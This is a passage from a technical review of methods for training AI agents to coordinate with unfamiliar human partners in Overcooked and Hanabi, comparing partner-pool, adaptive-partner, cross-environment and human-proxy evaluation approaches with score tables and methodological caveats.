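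A later method, CoMeDi, makes the handshake less useful by starting some training games from positions reached with a copy and others from positions reached with a different partner. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this reduces the problem without removing its cause, because the partners still gain by making others fail.

Training partners with biased rewards gives them different preferences about how to do the task. Yu and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2023 called hidden-utility self-play. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes it as modelling human biases as hidden reward functions. A person may avoid a chore or insist on doing a favourite one even if this lowers the team's score, which a self-play agent trained only on the score would never do.

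*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to make test partners for a burrito-making game. Some partners earned 20 extra points for washing plates, while others lost 30. Simmons and colleagues object that the designer must choose which preferences to include, so the pool may reflect the designer's ideas about people more than how people actually vary.

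### Generating new partners

A pool of separately trained partners always has gaps between one partner's behavior and another's. Liang and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with GAMMA, a method that trains a single network to imitate many partners and then produce new ones.

The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises how the player behaved. Its decoder uses z and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training also pushes the values of z towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so the designer can draw a random z from this distribution and use the decoder with that z as a partner. A z between those of two known partners may produce a partner that mixes their habits.

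The agent plays each training game with a newly generated partner and learns by reinforcement learning, as in fictitious co-play. In the study with 80 people, this improved on each of the three population methods that Liang and colleagues tested. In Multi-Strategy Counter, people averaged 64 points with an agent trained on a maximum-entropy pool and 88 with an agent trained with partners generated from that pool.

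A generator can combine the habits of partners in its training pool in new ways, but it can't supply a habit that none of them has. CoMeDi's pool for this kitchen contained no partners that made tomato soup, because mixing onion cooks and tomato cooks can leave a pot that neither can use. The generated partners never used tomatoes either, and the resulting agent did badly with people.

GAMMA can also use human data. Liang and colleagues trained some generators on recorded human games, with 20 to 50 recordings available. In another version, they trained the generator on artificial partners, adjusted it using the human recordings, and then sampled z near the human average. This version scored highest in both kitchens, 60% and 43% above the best earlier method.

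### Searching for the agent's weaknesses

With random sampling, the agent spends much of its training with partners it already handles well. GOAT, a method by Chaudhary and colleagues, adds a second network, called the adversary, to find partners the agent still cooperates poorly with. The adversary can choose only among partners from a GAMMA generator. The generator is frozen, so the adversary can't train the generator to produce partners that use secret handshakes.

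The measure of trouble is regret, the difference between what a partner scores with its own copy and what it scores with the agent. The full objective is

min over π_C, max over π_A, of E[J(π_P, π_P) − J(π_P, π_C)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π_C | the agent in training |
| π_A | the adversary, which turns a random z into a new value, z′ |
| π_P | the partner that the frozen decoder produces from z′ |
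| J(π_P, π_P) | the partner's expected score with its own copy |
| J(π_P, π_C) | the partner's expected score with the agent |
| E | the average over random values of z |

In each round of training, the program generates a partner and has it play once with a copy of itself and once with the agent. Regret is the first score minus the second. The adversary learns to increase regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. The agent can't affect the first score, so it can reduce regret only by cooperating better.

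The first score is there to steer the adversary away from useless partners. Suppose the generator offers three:

| Partner | Score with its copy | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Carries onions around the counter | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Passes onions across the counter | 90 | 30 | 60 |

An adversary that looked for the agent's lowest score would choose the partner in the corner, from whom the agent can learn nothing. One that looked for the highest regret would choose the partner who passes onions, with whom the agent could score 60 more points. When Chaudhary and colleagues trained an adversary to minimise the score, it kept choosing poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner. An adversary trained on regret kept moving to new kinds of partner as the agent improved.

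The adversary may also neglect beginners, because a clumsy partner scores poorly with a copy of itself and so usually has low regret. Yet clumsy partners were the most valuable addition to the pool in fictitious co-play.

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GOAT with partners generated only from artificial play, then tested it with 40 people. It scored 38% higher than GAMMA in Multi-Strategy Counter. The two agents' scores did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit, and the team suspects this is because both were close to the best possible score.

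### Identifying the partner during play

Better practice partners don't guarantee that the agent will adapt, as the signalling game showed. Some researchers therefore change the agent instead of the pool of partners.

Ni and colleagues replace the single best response with several specialists, each a best response to one group of partners. To form the groups, they divide the score two partners get together by the scores they get with copies of themselves, and put partners who do well together in the same group. During play, other networks predict what the new partner is trying to do, such as fetching an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist for the most similar group. With new artificial partners, this matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens.

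Ahmad and colleagues instead give one agent several skills. A manager network watches the game and chooses one of up to six skills, and a second network picks the individual moves. In earlier methods, the skills often all turned into the same behaviour. To prevent this, Ahmad and colleagues add a bonus to the second network's reward:

KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s))

Here π(a | s, z) is the probability of each action a in situation s under skill z, and π(a | s) is the average over all skills. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ and is zero when they are identical. The bonus therefore rewards skills that lead to distinctive actions.

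The agent trained with 16 artificial partners of different styles and skill levels. Ahmad and colleagues then compared it with HiPT, an earlier skill-based method, in sessions with 24 people.

| Kitchen | HiPT | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 |

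These averages correspond to gains of 30% to 75%, although Ahmad and colleagues give the range as 22% to 47%. HiPT was also a weaker competitor than fictitious co-play, which was trained with the same 16 partners and had beaten HiPT in all five kitchens when paired with a human proxy. Ahmad and colleagues did not test fictitious co-play with people.

Yang and colleagues studied a harder situation, in which the agent often can't see its partner. In their burrito kitchen, each player sees only the seven-by-seven square of tiles around them. Their agent has two additional networks that make predictions from what it has seen so far. One estimates where the partner is now and where it will go. The other predicts what the partner will do in the next few steps and over the rest of the game. Training corrects these predictions using the partner's actual positions and actions, but the finished agent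 has to rely on its own view.

They also changed the generator of practice partners. Different habits can look alike when the view is limited, so they first trained a generator on what both players could see. They then trained a second generator, using only one player's view, to organise its partners in the same way.

In an open kitchen with artificial test partners, the two changes together raised the average score from GAMMA's 163.3 to 249.0. The new generator alone reached 181.6 and the prediction networks alone reached 183.1, so most of the benefit came from combining them. Only making GAMMA's network as large as the new agent's lowered the score to 145.8.

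Yang and colleagues then had 66 people play one two-minute game with each of three agents, without knowing which was which.

| | GAMMA | GOAT | Intention-predicting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 355.7 | 370.4 | 476.0 |
| First choice of | 10 people | 8 people | 48 people |

The new agent's lead in both score and preference is large and statistically significant. This is good evidence that predicting a hidden partner's behaviour helps in this game, and the agent needed no recordings of people. The study didn't include a cloned-partner agent, a fictitious co-play agent or pairs of people, so it can't show how close the agent comes to a human teammate. The results also cast some doubt on how widely GOAT's advantage over GAMMA applies, because the two scored about the same here and slightly more people put GAMMA first.

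### Partners with human limits

A half-trained agent makes mistakes, but probably not for the same reasons as people. Simmons and colleagues built partners that are imperfect in more human ways, using published measurements of reaction time and perception instead of recordings of people doing the task.

In the game, two players land a spacecraft. One controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. The 45 practice partners receive information late, and their key presses take effect after a further delay. These two delays total about 140 to 190 milliseconds. The partners also need a short recovery period between key presses, and they fail to notice small changes in speed and tilt. Each partner has its own delays and sensitivity and learned to fly as well as it could within those limits.

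Simmons and colleagues tested whether the constrained partners behave like people by comparing the partners' solo flights with those of 20 volunteers. The volunteers pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, the constrained partners 1.62 times and ordinary agents 6.12 times. Across 22 measures of play, the constrained partners were closer to the volunteers than ordinary agents were. However, they were still about 3.5 times as far from the volunteers as two random halves of the volunteer group were from each other.

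This realism did not lead to higher scores. Simmons and colleagues compared three pools of 45 practice partners each, and also trained agents that each had a single partner learning alongside them. They then tested every agent with artificial partners of all four kinds:

| Practice partners | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 250.8 |
| Population-based training | 251.7 |
| Fictitious co-play | 244.4 |
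| A single partner that learns alongside the agent | 227.7 |

The top three agents performed very similarly. When Simmons and colleagues counted only partners of kinds that neither agent in a comparison had trained with, the constrained-partner agent was statistically indistinguishable from the population-based and fictitious co-play agents. It scored about 21 points higher than the fictitious co-play agent when paired with new constrained partners, but those partners were made by the same procedure as the ones it had trained with.

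The result does not support the idea that practice partners should resemble people, but most of the test partners had fast, precise reactions, so realistic practice had little chance to help. The decisive test will be a study that Simmons and colleagues have planned, in which 100 people will play with all four types of agent.

### Partners that adapt back

In all of these pools, the practice partner follows a fixed policy, but people change their behaviour in response to the agent. The two players may each wait for the other to start, or both may switch to match the other, swap sides and clash again.

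Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, train agents for this situation. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks can make any of three salads, but they can't talk, and both must contribute an ingredient to the same one. The training has three levels:

1. **Level 0.** The designer writes fixed partners, which don't respond to the other player.
2. **Level 1.** Several agents each train with a set of level 0 partners, and learn to adapt to them.
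3. **Level 2.** The final agent trains with the level 1 agents, which adapt to whatever it does.

Each level is frozen before the next one trains. This resembles the k-level reasoning that Cui and colleagues used in Hanabi, but with several partners at each level. Biswas and colleagues prove that private signals can't develop at any level if the level 0 partners use none and some policy can cooperate perfectly with every partner in each set. The second condition is hard to meet, because an agent usually needs some time to find out who its partner is.

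The agents learned complementary roles. Level 1 agents waited, choosing a salad only after their partner had in 85.5% of games with a fixed partner. Level 2 agents learned to lead, choosing first in 79.6% of games. When some partners could make only certain salads, level 2 agents also learned to test their partners. They picked up one ingredient, watched how the partner reacted, and often switched to another salad if the partner couldn't help with the first.

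Earlier methods for adapting to a partner succeeded in about 95% of games with fixed partners, but in only 35% to 56% with partners that adapt. Biswas and colleagues then retrained the same agent designs with adaptive partners:

| Agent design | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
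| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Every design improved, and three earlier designs overtook NestRL's own. The choice of practice partners therefore seems to matter more here than the agent's design. The test partners were new, but they were level 1 agents like those used in the nested training, so this comparison favours the right-hand column.

A study with 25 people is a fairer test. Each person played ten games with NestRL and ten with PACE, which had trained with fixed partners. People completed 79.6% of their games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). With NestRL, the success rate tended to rise over each set of five games, while with PACE it stayed flat. People also rated NestRL as more adaptive and felt less rushed with it.

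The method needed no recordings of people, but the designer had to write the level 0 partners by hand, which was manageable with three known salads. If the designer can't list a task's possible conventions in advance, the fixed partners would have to come from elsewhere, such as a self-play pool, and could then use private signals.

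## Varying the task as well as the partner

The Overcooked agents described so far trained and were tested in the same kitchen. Such an agent can score well by memorising a routine, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking up whatever is there. The routine fails if a partner stands in the way or somebody moves the onions. An agent that trains in a different kitchen every game can't rely on a routine, so it has to learn more general rules, like fetching onions from wherever they are and getting out of the other cook's way.

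Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a training method in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. The agent plays only with copies of itself, but the task changes from game to game. They predicted that this would prepare it for unfamiliar partners as well as unfamiliar tasks.

### Two agents and two squares

The first test of the idea was a small game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid, and they lose 1 point at each step. They earn 3 points for every step in which they stand on different green squares. Both squares are equally far from both agents, so the agents have to work out who takes which.

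Self-play agents settle this by a private convention and do badly with unfamiliar partners. Fictitious co-play agents can learn to go up when their partner goes down, but they fail when the squares move. Jha and colleagues trained a third kind of agent on random starting positions and random squares, excluding the original arrangement. When tested in that arrangement with separately trained partners, it scored 0.931 out of 1. An agent that responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955. The difference equals a delay of about one and a half steps in a 100-step game.

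The advantage was smaller in absolute terms when the researchers added two pink squares and rewarded either colour, which doubled the number of arrangements that work. These are the scores with separately trained partners:

| Positions | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.083 | 0.251 | 0.404 |
| New | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.446 |

Varied training still did best, but its score in the original arrangement was less than half its score with one colour. Varying the task seems to reduce the trouble caused by competing conventions without removing it.

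### A hundred quadrillion kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens as follows:

1. It picks one of the five standard kitchens at random and removes everything except the walls.
2. It places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point where a cook can reach them.
3. It adds a second set of these objects along the remaining walls.
4. It places the two cooks at random, one on each side if a counter divides the kitchen.
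5. It rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees, and rejects any that match a kitchen reserved for testing.

The program can produce about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The recipe, the controls and the reward are the same in all of them.

The researchers compared the resulting agents with agents trained by self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner makes some moves at random and an extra network predicts the partner's actions. For these three methods, they trained agents separately in each standard kitchen. Every method had 3 billion training steps.

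In the five standard kitchens, the cross-environment agents averaged 130.5 points in cross-play, more than any of the other three methods, even though only the other methods' agents had trained in those kitchens. Training the cross-environment agents for another 100 million steps in the test kitchen raised their score. Fictitious co-play and E3T scored 0 in all 100 newly generated kitchens. The extra training in a single kitchen made the cross-environment agents do worse in these new kitchens.

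Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half for Counter Circuit and half for Coordination Ring. People scored more with the cross-environment agent than with fictitious co-play (p < 0.001), but less than with E3T. Yet they rated the two cross-environment agents highest as partners, and rated the version with extra training significantly higher than E3T (p < 0.01). The original version also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gives way and adapts even when the person's plan is poor, which is pleasant for the person but lowers the score.

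The researchers interpret the low collision rate as a general norm that the agent learned from varied kitchens. A simpler explanation for much of the benefit may be that moving the pots and onions exposes the agent to more situations. Gessler and colleagues had already raised cross-play scores by starting self-play games from more varied situations in the same kitchen. The study didn't compare the two methods, so it can't show whether agents learn anything from new kitchens that they wouldn't learn from varied starting states.

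### Varying partners and kitchens together

Training with varied partners as well as varied kitchens did not work at first. When Jha and colleagues combined their method with E3T's partly random partners, the cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspected that combining random partners with changing kitchens made training too noisy, and that the agent needed a larger network and more training time.

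Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, published a more successful combination, called cross-environment co-play. It has two stages:

1. **Build the partners.** Six agents each train in self-play across generated kitchens. The designer saves early, middle and late versions of each, as in fictitious co-play.
2. **Train the cooperator.** The designer freezes these partners. A new agent then plays with them in generated kitchens, so that both the partner and the kitchen vary.

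The partners have to train across kitchens too, because a partner that knew only one kitchen would be useless in the others.

The new agent also learns to predict what the game will look like one step later. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, summarises everything the agent has seen so far as a list of numbers, z. From z and the agent's own action a, a second network gives a probability for the next state s′. Training maximises

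average score − λ × average of [−log p(s′ | z, a)]

where λ sets the weight of the prediction task. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, the agent can predict the new onion count only by anticipating that move. The prediction task therefore rewards a summary that contains information about the partner as well as the kitchen.

Zhang and colleagues used a foraging game with two goals to separate the two sources of variety. Both players must reach the same goal and stay there. They tested four methods with new partners and new goal positions. Below, J_m(π, p) is the expected score of agent π with partner p in task m.

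| Method | What training maximises | Result with new partners and new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | J_m(π, π) in one task | Failed |
| Fictitious co-play | average of J_m(π, p) over partners | Failed |
| Cross-environment cooperation | average of J_m(π, π) over tasks | About half the best score |
| Cross-environment co-play | average of J_m(π, p) over tasks and partners | Best score |

Cross-environment cooperation did well on new goals with a familiar partner, and its score dropped only when the partner was also new. So in this game, varied tasks did not stop self-play agents from forming private conventions. The comparison doesn't show that varied partners alone explain the winning method's advantage, because that method also includes the prediction task. When Zhang and colleagues removed that task in Overcooked, cross-play scores fell clearly.

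On a measure of partner variety that is 0 when all partners act alike in the same situation, the new method's partners averaged 0.299 in the standard kitchens, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play and 0.429 for CoMeDi. Greater partner variety therefore can't explain the improvement over those methods, which most likely comes from the varied kitchens and the prediction task.

In Overcooked, the new method had the highest average cross-play score in both the standard kitchens and 100 new ones. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play one game with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. People scored significantly more with the new agent than with any of the others, which included cross-environment cooperation and four methods that had trained in the test kitchen. They also rated the new agent the most adaptive and the least frustrating. This is strong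 evidence that an agent trained without human data can work well with people in a kitchen it has never practised in. But the study left out E3T, the only method that had outscored cross-environment cooperation when playing with people.

The agent's internal summary also contained information about its partner's skill. A simple classifier could use the summary to tell whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy rose during the game. The agent acted on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually dropped its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot and left the partner to finish the other. With a beginner, it tended to fill the upper pot itself, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

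### Blocking states instead of moving walls

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also start from the idea of varied environments, but they leave the kitchen as it is. Their program picks a state from earlier games and penalises a practice partner for coming close to it. A partner that loses points for passing one side of the counter, for example, learns to go round the other side. The partner's reward at each step becomes

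r − α/(d + ε)

where r is the normal reward, d is the distance between the new state and the blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the program blocks several states, it subtracts a penalty for each.

Two policies train side by side. The partner policy is given information about which states carry a penalty, and it plays with copies of itself. The agent doesn't get this information, receives the normal reward, and plays with either a copy of itself or the partner policy. Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless. The program therefore estimates how much each block lowers the partner's score and gradually chooses the most damaging blocks less often.

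The agent always plays the original game in the original kitchen, and only its partner's habits change, although Kang and colleagues call the penalised games virtual environments. The method is therefore closer to training partners with biased rewards than to cross-environment cooperation, and it does not prepare the agent for a new kitchen.

It works very well in the kitchens it trains in, as these cross-play scores show:

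| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment cooperation | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Without the penalised partners, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. In a study with 40 people, state blocking also had the highest score in all five standard kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. Kang and colleagues trained state blocking in the test kitchens and tuned its settings for each environment, so part of its lead over cross-environment cooperation is to be expected.

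The table also weakens the claim that training in varied kitchens prepares an agent for new partners better than training with varied partners. Fictitious co-play beat cross-environment cooperation in three of these four kitchens, the reverse of the average result Jha and colleagues reported. A designer who knows exactly where the agent will work may do better to train it there with varied partners.

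### Harder tests

The "new" kitchens in these experiments resembled the ones used in training. Jha and colleagues kept the exact arrangements of the five standard kitchens out of training, but every training kitchen used the walls of one of the five. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues object in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) that this amounts to training on variations of the test.

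In their own benchmark, the training program places the walls as well as the objects, without basing the layouts on the test kitchens. In the best method, a second network learns to design the training kitchens. Agents trained this way averaged 13 points in the five standard kitchens. They delivered two or more soups in only 14.6% of games. An agent with the same network design that had trained in all five kitchens averaged 217 points, so the network was large enough for the task.

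Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained the agents of Jha and colleagues and tested them in 32 other kitchens, many of them mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of a simple square room. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 games, compared with 19.9 points for the benchmark's own best method. Ruhdorfer and colleagues describe this test as preliminary, but the low score suggests that the agents had learned to cook only in five familiar floor plans.

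The benchmark's low scores don't prove that training on varied kitchens can't work. Its agents trained for about 400 million steps, less than a seventh of what Jha and colleagues used, and roughly a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to complete. Generating kitchens more carefully may help. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) used 6,000 generated kitchens of one size, and its agent, when paired with a human proxy, outscored the competing methods in all five unseen test kitchens.

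Choosing better combinations of kitchen and partner is another option. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, did this before Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had successfully combined the two kinds of variety. Their program generates a kitchen and a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random moves. It plays several games with each combination and calculates

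variance of the scores / (average score)²

It then trains the agent on the combinations with the highest values, where results are least consistent. Dividing the variance by the squared average makes kitchens with different typical scores comparable. A kitchen where the agent scores 20 or 60 equally often has a value of 0.25, as does one where it scores 100 or 300 equally often.

Even the standard kitchens with their original walls are a limited test, because both cooks can see everything and rarely need to communicate. Gessler and colleagues concluded that these kitchens are unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination, since an agent can do well by coping with unfamiliar situations, without solving a coordination problem. Much of the earlier success in Overcooked may therefore reflect this robustness.

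In one of the hidden-recipe kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed as a harder test, the cook who knows the recipe has no reliable way to reveal it, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. A sensible pair could try out a signal, see whether the right soup results, and keep using the signal if it does. None of the methods they tested learned to do this well with strangers:

| Method | With own copies | With separately trained partners |
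|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Self-play from varied states | 161 | −55 |
| Other-play | 121 | −3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 35 | 6 |

A team that delivers nothing scores 0, so even the best result with strangers is barely better than doing nothing. Gessler and colleagues did not test agents trained across multiple kitchens. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing their method in these kitchens in future work.

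### Conventions that no kitchen contains

Training across many tasks can teach an agent any rule that the tasks themselves reward. For example, if the cook nearest the pot can fill it soonest, self-play agents trained in thousands of kitchens have good reason to leave the job to that cook, and a person may well expect the same.

Training on more tasks doesn't help an agent choose the option its partner expects when two options are equally good. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their practice partners across generated kitchens, but found that in one corner of Coordination Ring, some still preferred to carry an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise.

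To get this right at a first meeting, the agent needs to know what people in that place usually do. In some places, drivers flash their headlights to let another car go first, and in others they do it to warn that they won't stop. A simulator could contain thousands of road maps without including either meaning of the signal.

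## Testing the agent with people and with models of people

An agent trained without human data has never encountered human habits that its simulator leaves out. Designers have to test the agent with people, or with models of people called human proxies, to find out how much this matters. They also need a baseline to compare the results with. If they want to claim that the agent cooperates as well as a person, the right baseline depends on what they mean by that.

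### Four meanings of "as good as a person"

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Teams of one agent and one person score as well as all-human teams | All-human teams doing the same task |
| The agent is as good a partner to strangers as a person is | The same people, each paired with the agent and with an unfamiliar person |
| People can't tell the agent from a person, or don't have to adjust to it | Players' guesses about agents and real people, and records of how they behave with each |
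| People prefer the agent, or like it as much as a human partner | Ratings of agents and real people by players who don't know which is which |

An agent can be as good a partner to strangers as a person is, even if its teams score less than the best all-human teams. Suppose half the players use one convention and half use another. A pair scores 20 if their conventions match and 10 if they don't, so two people who are strangers average 15. An agent that knows only one of the conventions also averages 15 with strangers. But two people who agreed on a convention beforehand score 20, which is 5 more than the agent's average.

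Conversely, people may learn an agent's odd habits over twenty games and score as well as an all-human team, even though the agent was a poor partner in the first game. Such an agent is not human-compatible (able to work with people who have not already adapted to it). Researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether the people or the agent adapted. In Cramped Room, for example, people learned a self-play agent's fixed route and got out of its way.

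Whether an agent passes for a person is a separate matter. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2019 Hanabi study by Claire Liang and colleagues (not the team that developed GAMMA), which collected 246 completed surveys. One agent chose hints for what they would imply as well as what they literally stated, and 41% of its partners judged it to be human, compared with 24% for a simpler agent. The first agent was clearly more convincing, but 41% is hard to interpret without knowing how often players judge a real person to be human.

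Most studies with people compare agents with other agents and include no all-human teams. Examples are Hu and colleagues' test at a board-game club and the 114-person Overcooked study of fictitious co-play. These studies can show that one training method is better than another, but not how far either falls short of a human partner. In an early exception, Carroll and colleagues also compared their agents' results with those of two people playing together.

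### A standard test with artificial stand-ins

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat exactly. Another laboratory can't bring back Hu and colleagues' club members to test a new agent. Many researchers have therefore used human proxies, but each team built its own and usually kept it private. Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge to give everyone the same proxies for Hanabi.

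They collected 147,621 two- and three-player games from the website hanab.live. They then built two proxies for each team size, in two stages:

1. **Clone the players.** They trained a network with a memory of the game so far to predict each player's next action. They shuffled the colours during training, so that the network would treat them alike.
2. **Improve the clone by self-play.** They let the clone play with copies of itself and learn from the score, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. This is human-regularised self-play.

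The second stage minimises

(1 − λ) × L + λ × KL(π_clone(· | τ) ‖ π_proxy(· | τ))

Here L is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, τ is the player's history, and λ is the penalty's weight, set between 0.1 and 0.3 for these proxies. The KL term measures how much the proxy's policy differs from the clone's, and it becomes large if the proxy gives very low probability to a move that the clone often makes.

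The second stage was necessary because the clones often lost. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones lost all their lives in about 15% of games and the three-player clones in 71%. The finished proxies did so in less than 0.3% of games with either number of players.

The penalty was necessary too. Dizdarević and colleagues repeated the second stage without it, starting from the same three-player clone and keeping the other settings. The clone scored 7.19 with its own copies but 18.92 with two proxies, so it had learned the conventions even though it played unreliably. The agent trained without the penalty largely lost those conventions, scoring 3.99 with its own copies and only 6.93 with two proxies.

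Entrants can train on 3,079 released games, but they never receive the proxies. According to the announcement of the challenge (AH2AC2), an entrant registers for a single-use key. The entrant's agent then plays 1,000 games with proxies on the organisers' server, seeing only what a player at the table would see. This prevents entrants from repeatedly adjusting an agent to suit the test partners.

### The scores

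The initial leaderboard gives these averages with the proxies. "Limited" means the released games, and "all" means the full collection.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Cloned-partner training | limited | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
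| Human-regularised self-play | limited | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | none | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Cloning | limited | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *For reference: proxies together* | all | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| *For reference: cloned-partner training* | all | 22.59 | 18.80 |

With two players, off-belief learning came within 1.72 points of the proxies' own score, although it was trained without any human games. It beat every method that used the limited human data. This is the best result so far for training without human data in a game that depends on signalling, but the partners were models of people.

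The rest of the ranking is less informative about the methods themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues used the off-belief agent already trained by the original project and trained most of the others themselves. They did one training run each for plain self-play and fictitious co-play. The fictitious co-play pool had 144 partners, made up of 36 self-play agents saved at four stages each. A larger pool or a better network might have done better, so fictitious co-play's score of 14.01 doesn't prove that the method can't work in Hanabi.

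Predicting people's moves and being a good partner for them are clearly different skills. Cloned-partner training scored 19.41 although the clone it practised with played very badly. Cloning from the limited data averaged only 2.12 with the proxies, but it was the best of the entries at the challenge's optional second task, predicting what people did in games the agent has not seen. Its prediction error was 0.86, compared with 1.33 for off-belief learning and 10.82 for cloned-partner training.

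With three players, cloned-partner training dropped below other-play, and human-regularised self-play did best among the agents trained for the game. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, scored slightly higher, but it played only 100 games instead of 1,000. Its result is also a poor guide to newer language models. The team had no three-player version of the off-belief agent, so the table doesn't show whether its two-player lead would hold with three.

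Average scores also don't show how often teams run out of lives and score 0. Fictitious co-play and other-play had almost the same two-player average, but the median score was 16 for fictitious co-play and 19 for other-play. Other-play probably did better in a typical game but scored 0 more often. DeepSeek-R1's median with two players was 0, so at least half of its games ended with no lives left.

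The challenge gives those games a score of 0, while Hu and colleagues counted the cards already played, so other-play's 13.91 here and its 15.75 with club members are not comparable. Fukushima and colleagues calculated average scores both ways for three sets of two-player games:

| Players | Lost games score 0 | Cards played still count |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| A person and a rule-based agent | 7.2 | 12.1 |
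| Two rule-based agents | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Under the published rules, mixed teams did clearly worse than pairs of agents, but the difference disappeared when the cards still counted. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether a study finds that people and agents work badly together.

### How closely the proxies resemble people

Dizdarević and colleagues compared the proxies with human games. In unseen two-player games, the proxies' most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the original clones. The person's move was among the proxy's top four choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information as people did about the cards they played.

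These are reasonable checks, but the last two compare only averages, and very different strategies can have the same averages. The researchers also checked a sample game move by move and found that most moves followed the players' conventions. Many of the mistakes looked human, such as applying a convention in the wrong situation. The researchers acknowledge that the real test would be to have people play with the proxies and compare the experience to playing with other people.

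Cloning may miss the habits that most distinguish people from agents. Fukushima and Puphal trained their own clone on 1,700 of the challenge's released games. It learned the common rule that a colour hint marks a playable card, but it seemed not to learn the finesse. When people played a card just after a colour hint about a different one, they failed 61.3 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted, while the clone failed 5.7 points more often than predicted.

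A clone of level 5 off-belief play, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of its source's conventions. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the human clone lost the finesse because finesses are rare in the data.

Another possible reason is that the human clone had few genuine finesses to respond to. It lost every game with its own copy, so the researchers tested it with a level 5 partner, which doesn't use the finesse. The challenge's two-player proxies, which Fukushima and Puphal did not test, learned from about 60 times as many games as the clone and may have kept more of the rare conventions.

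The proxies also represent an unusual group of people. All the games follow the H-group conventions, the website community's published system. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that these are a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy, and that players combine them differently, but a family playing Hanabi at home may know none of them. An agent could do well with the family and badly with the proxies, or the other way round.

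The community's games are also a selected sample. The lowest score in the two-player collection is 1, so the collection seems to contain no games that ended with all lives lost. The filtered open games average 23.45, whereas Fukushima and Puphal found an average of 18.52 in a less selective sample from the same website.

Off-belief learning's score of 21.04 therefore does not show that it outperforms human pairs, who scored 18.52, because its partners were modelled on successful games and almost never lost. Scores depend heavily on the test partner. In earlier studies, level 4 off-belief agents scored only about 16 to 17 with the less reliable clones.

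### When people score well but dislike the partner

Only human players can describe what it is like to play with an agent. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked them in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They compared SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules, with an other-play agent trained with the auxiliary task that had given the best cross-play scores. Each was the strongest of its kind at the time. They expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular, because its training was designed for unfamiliar partners.

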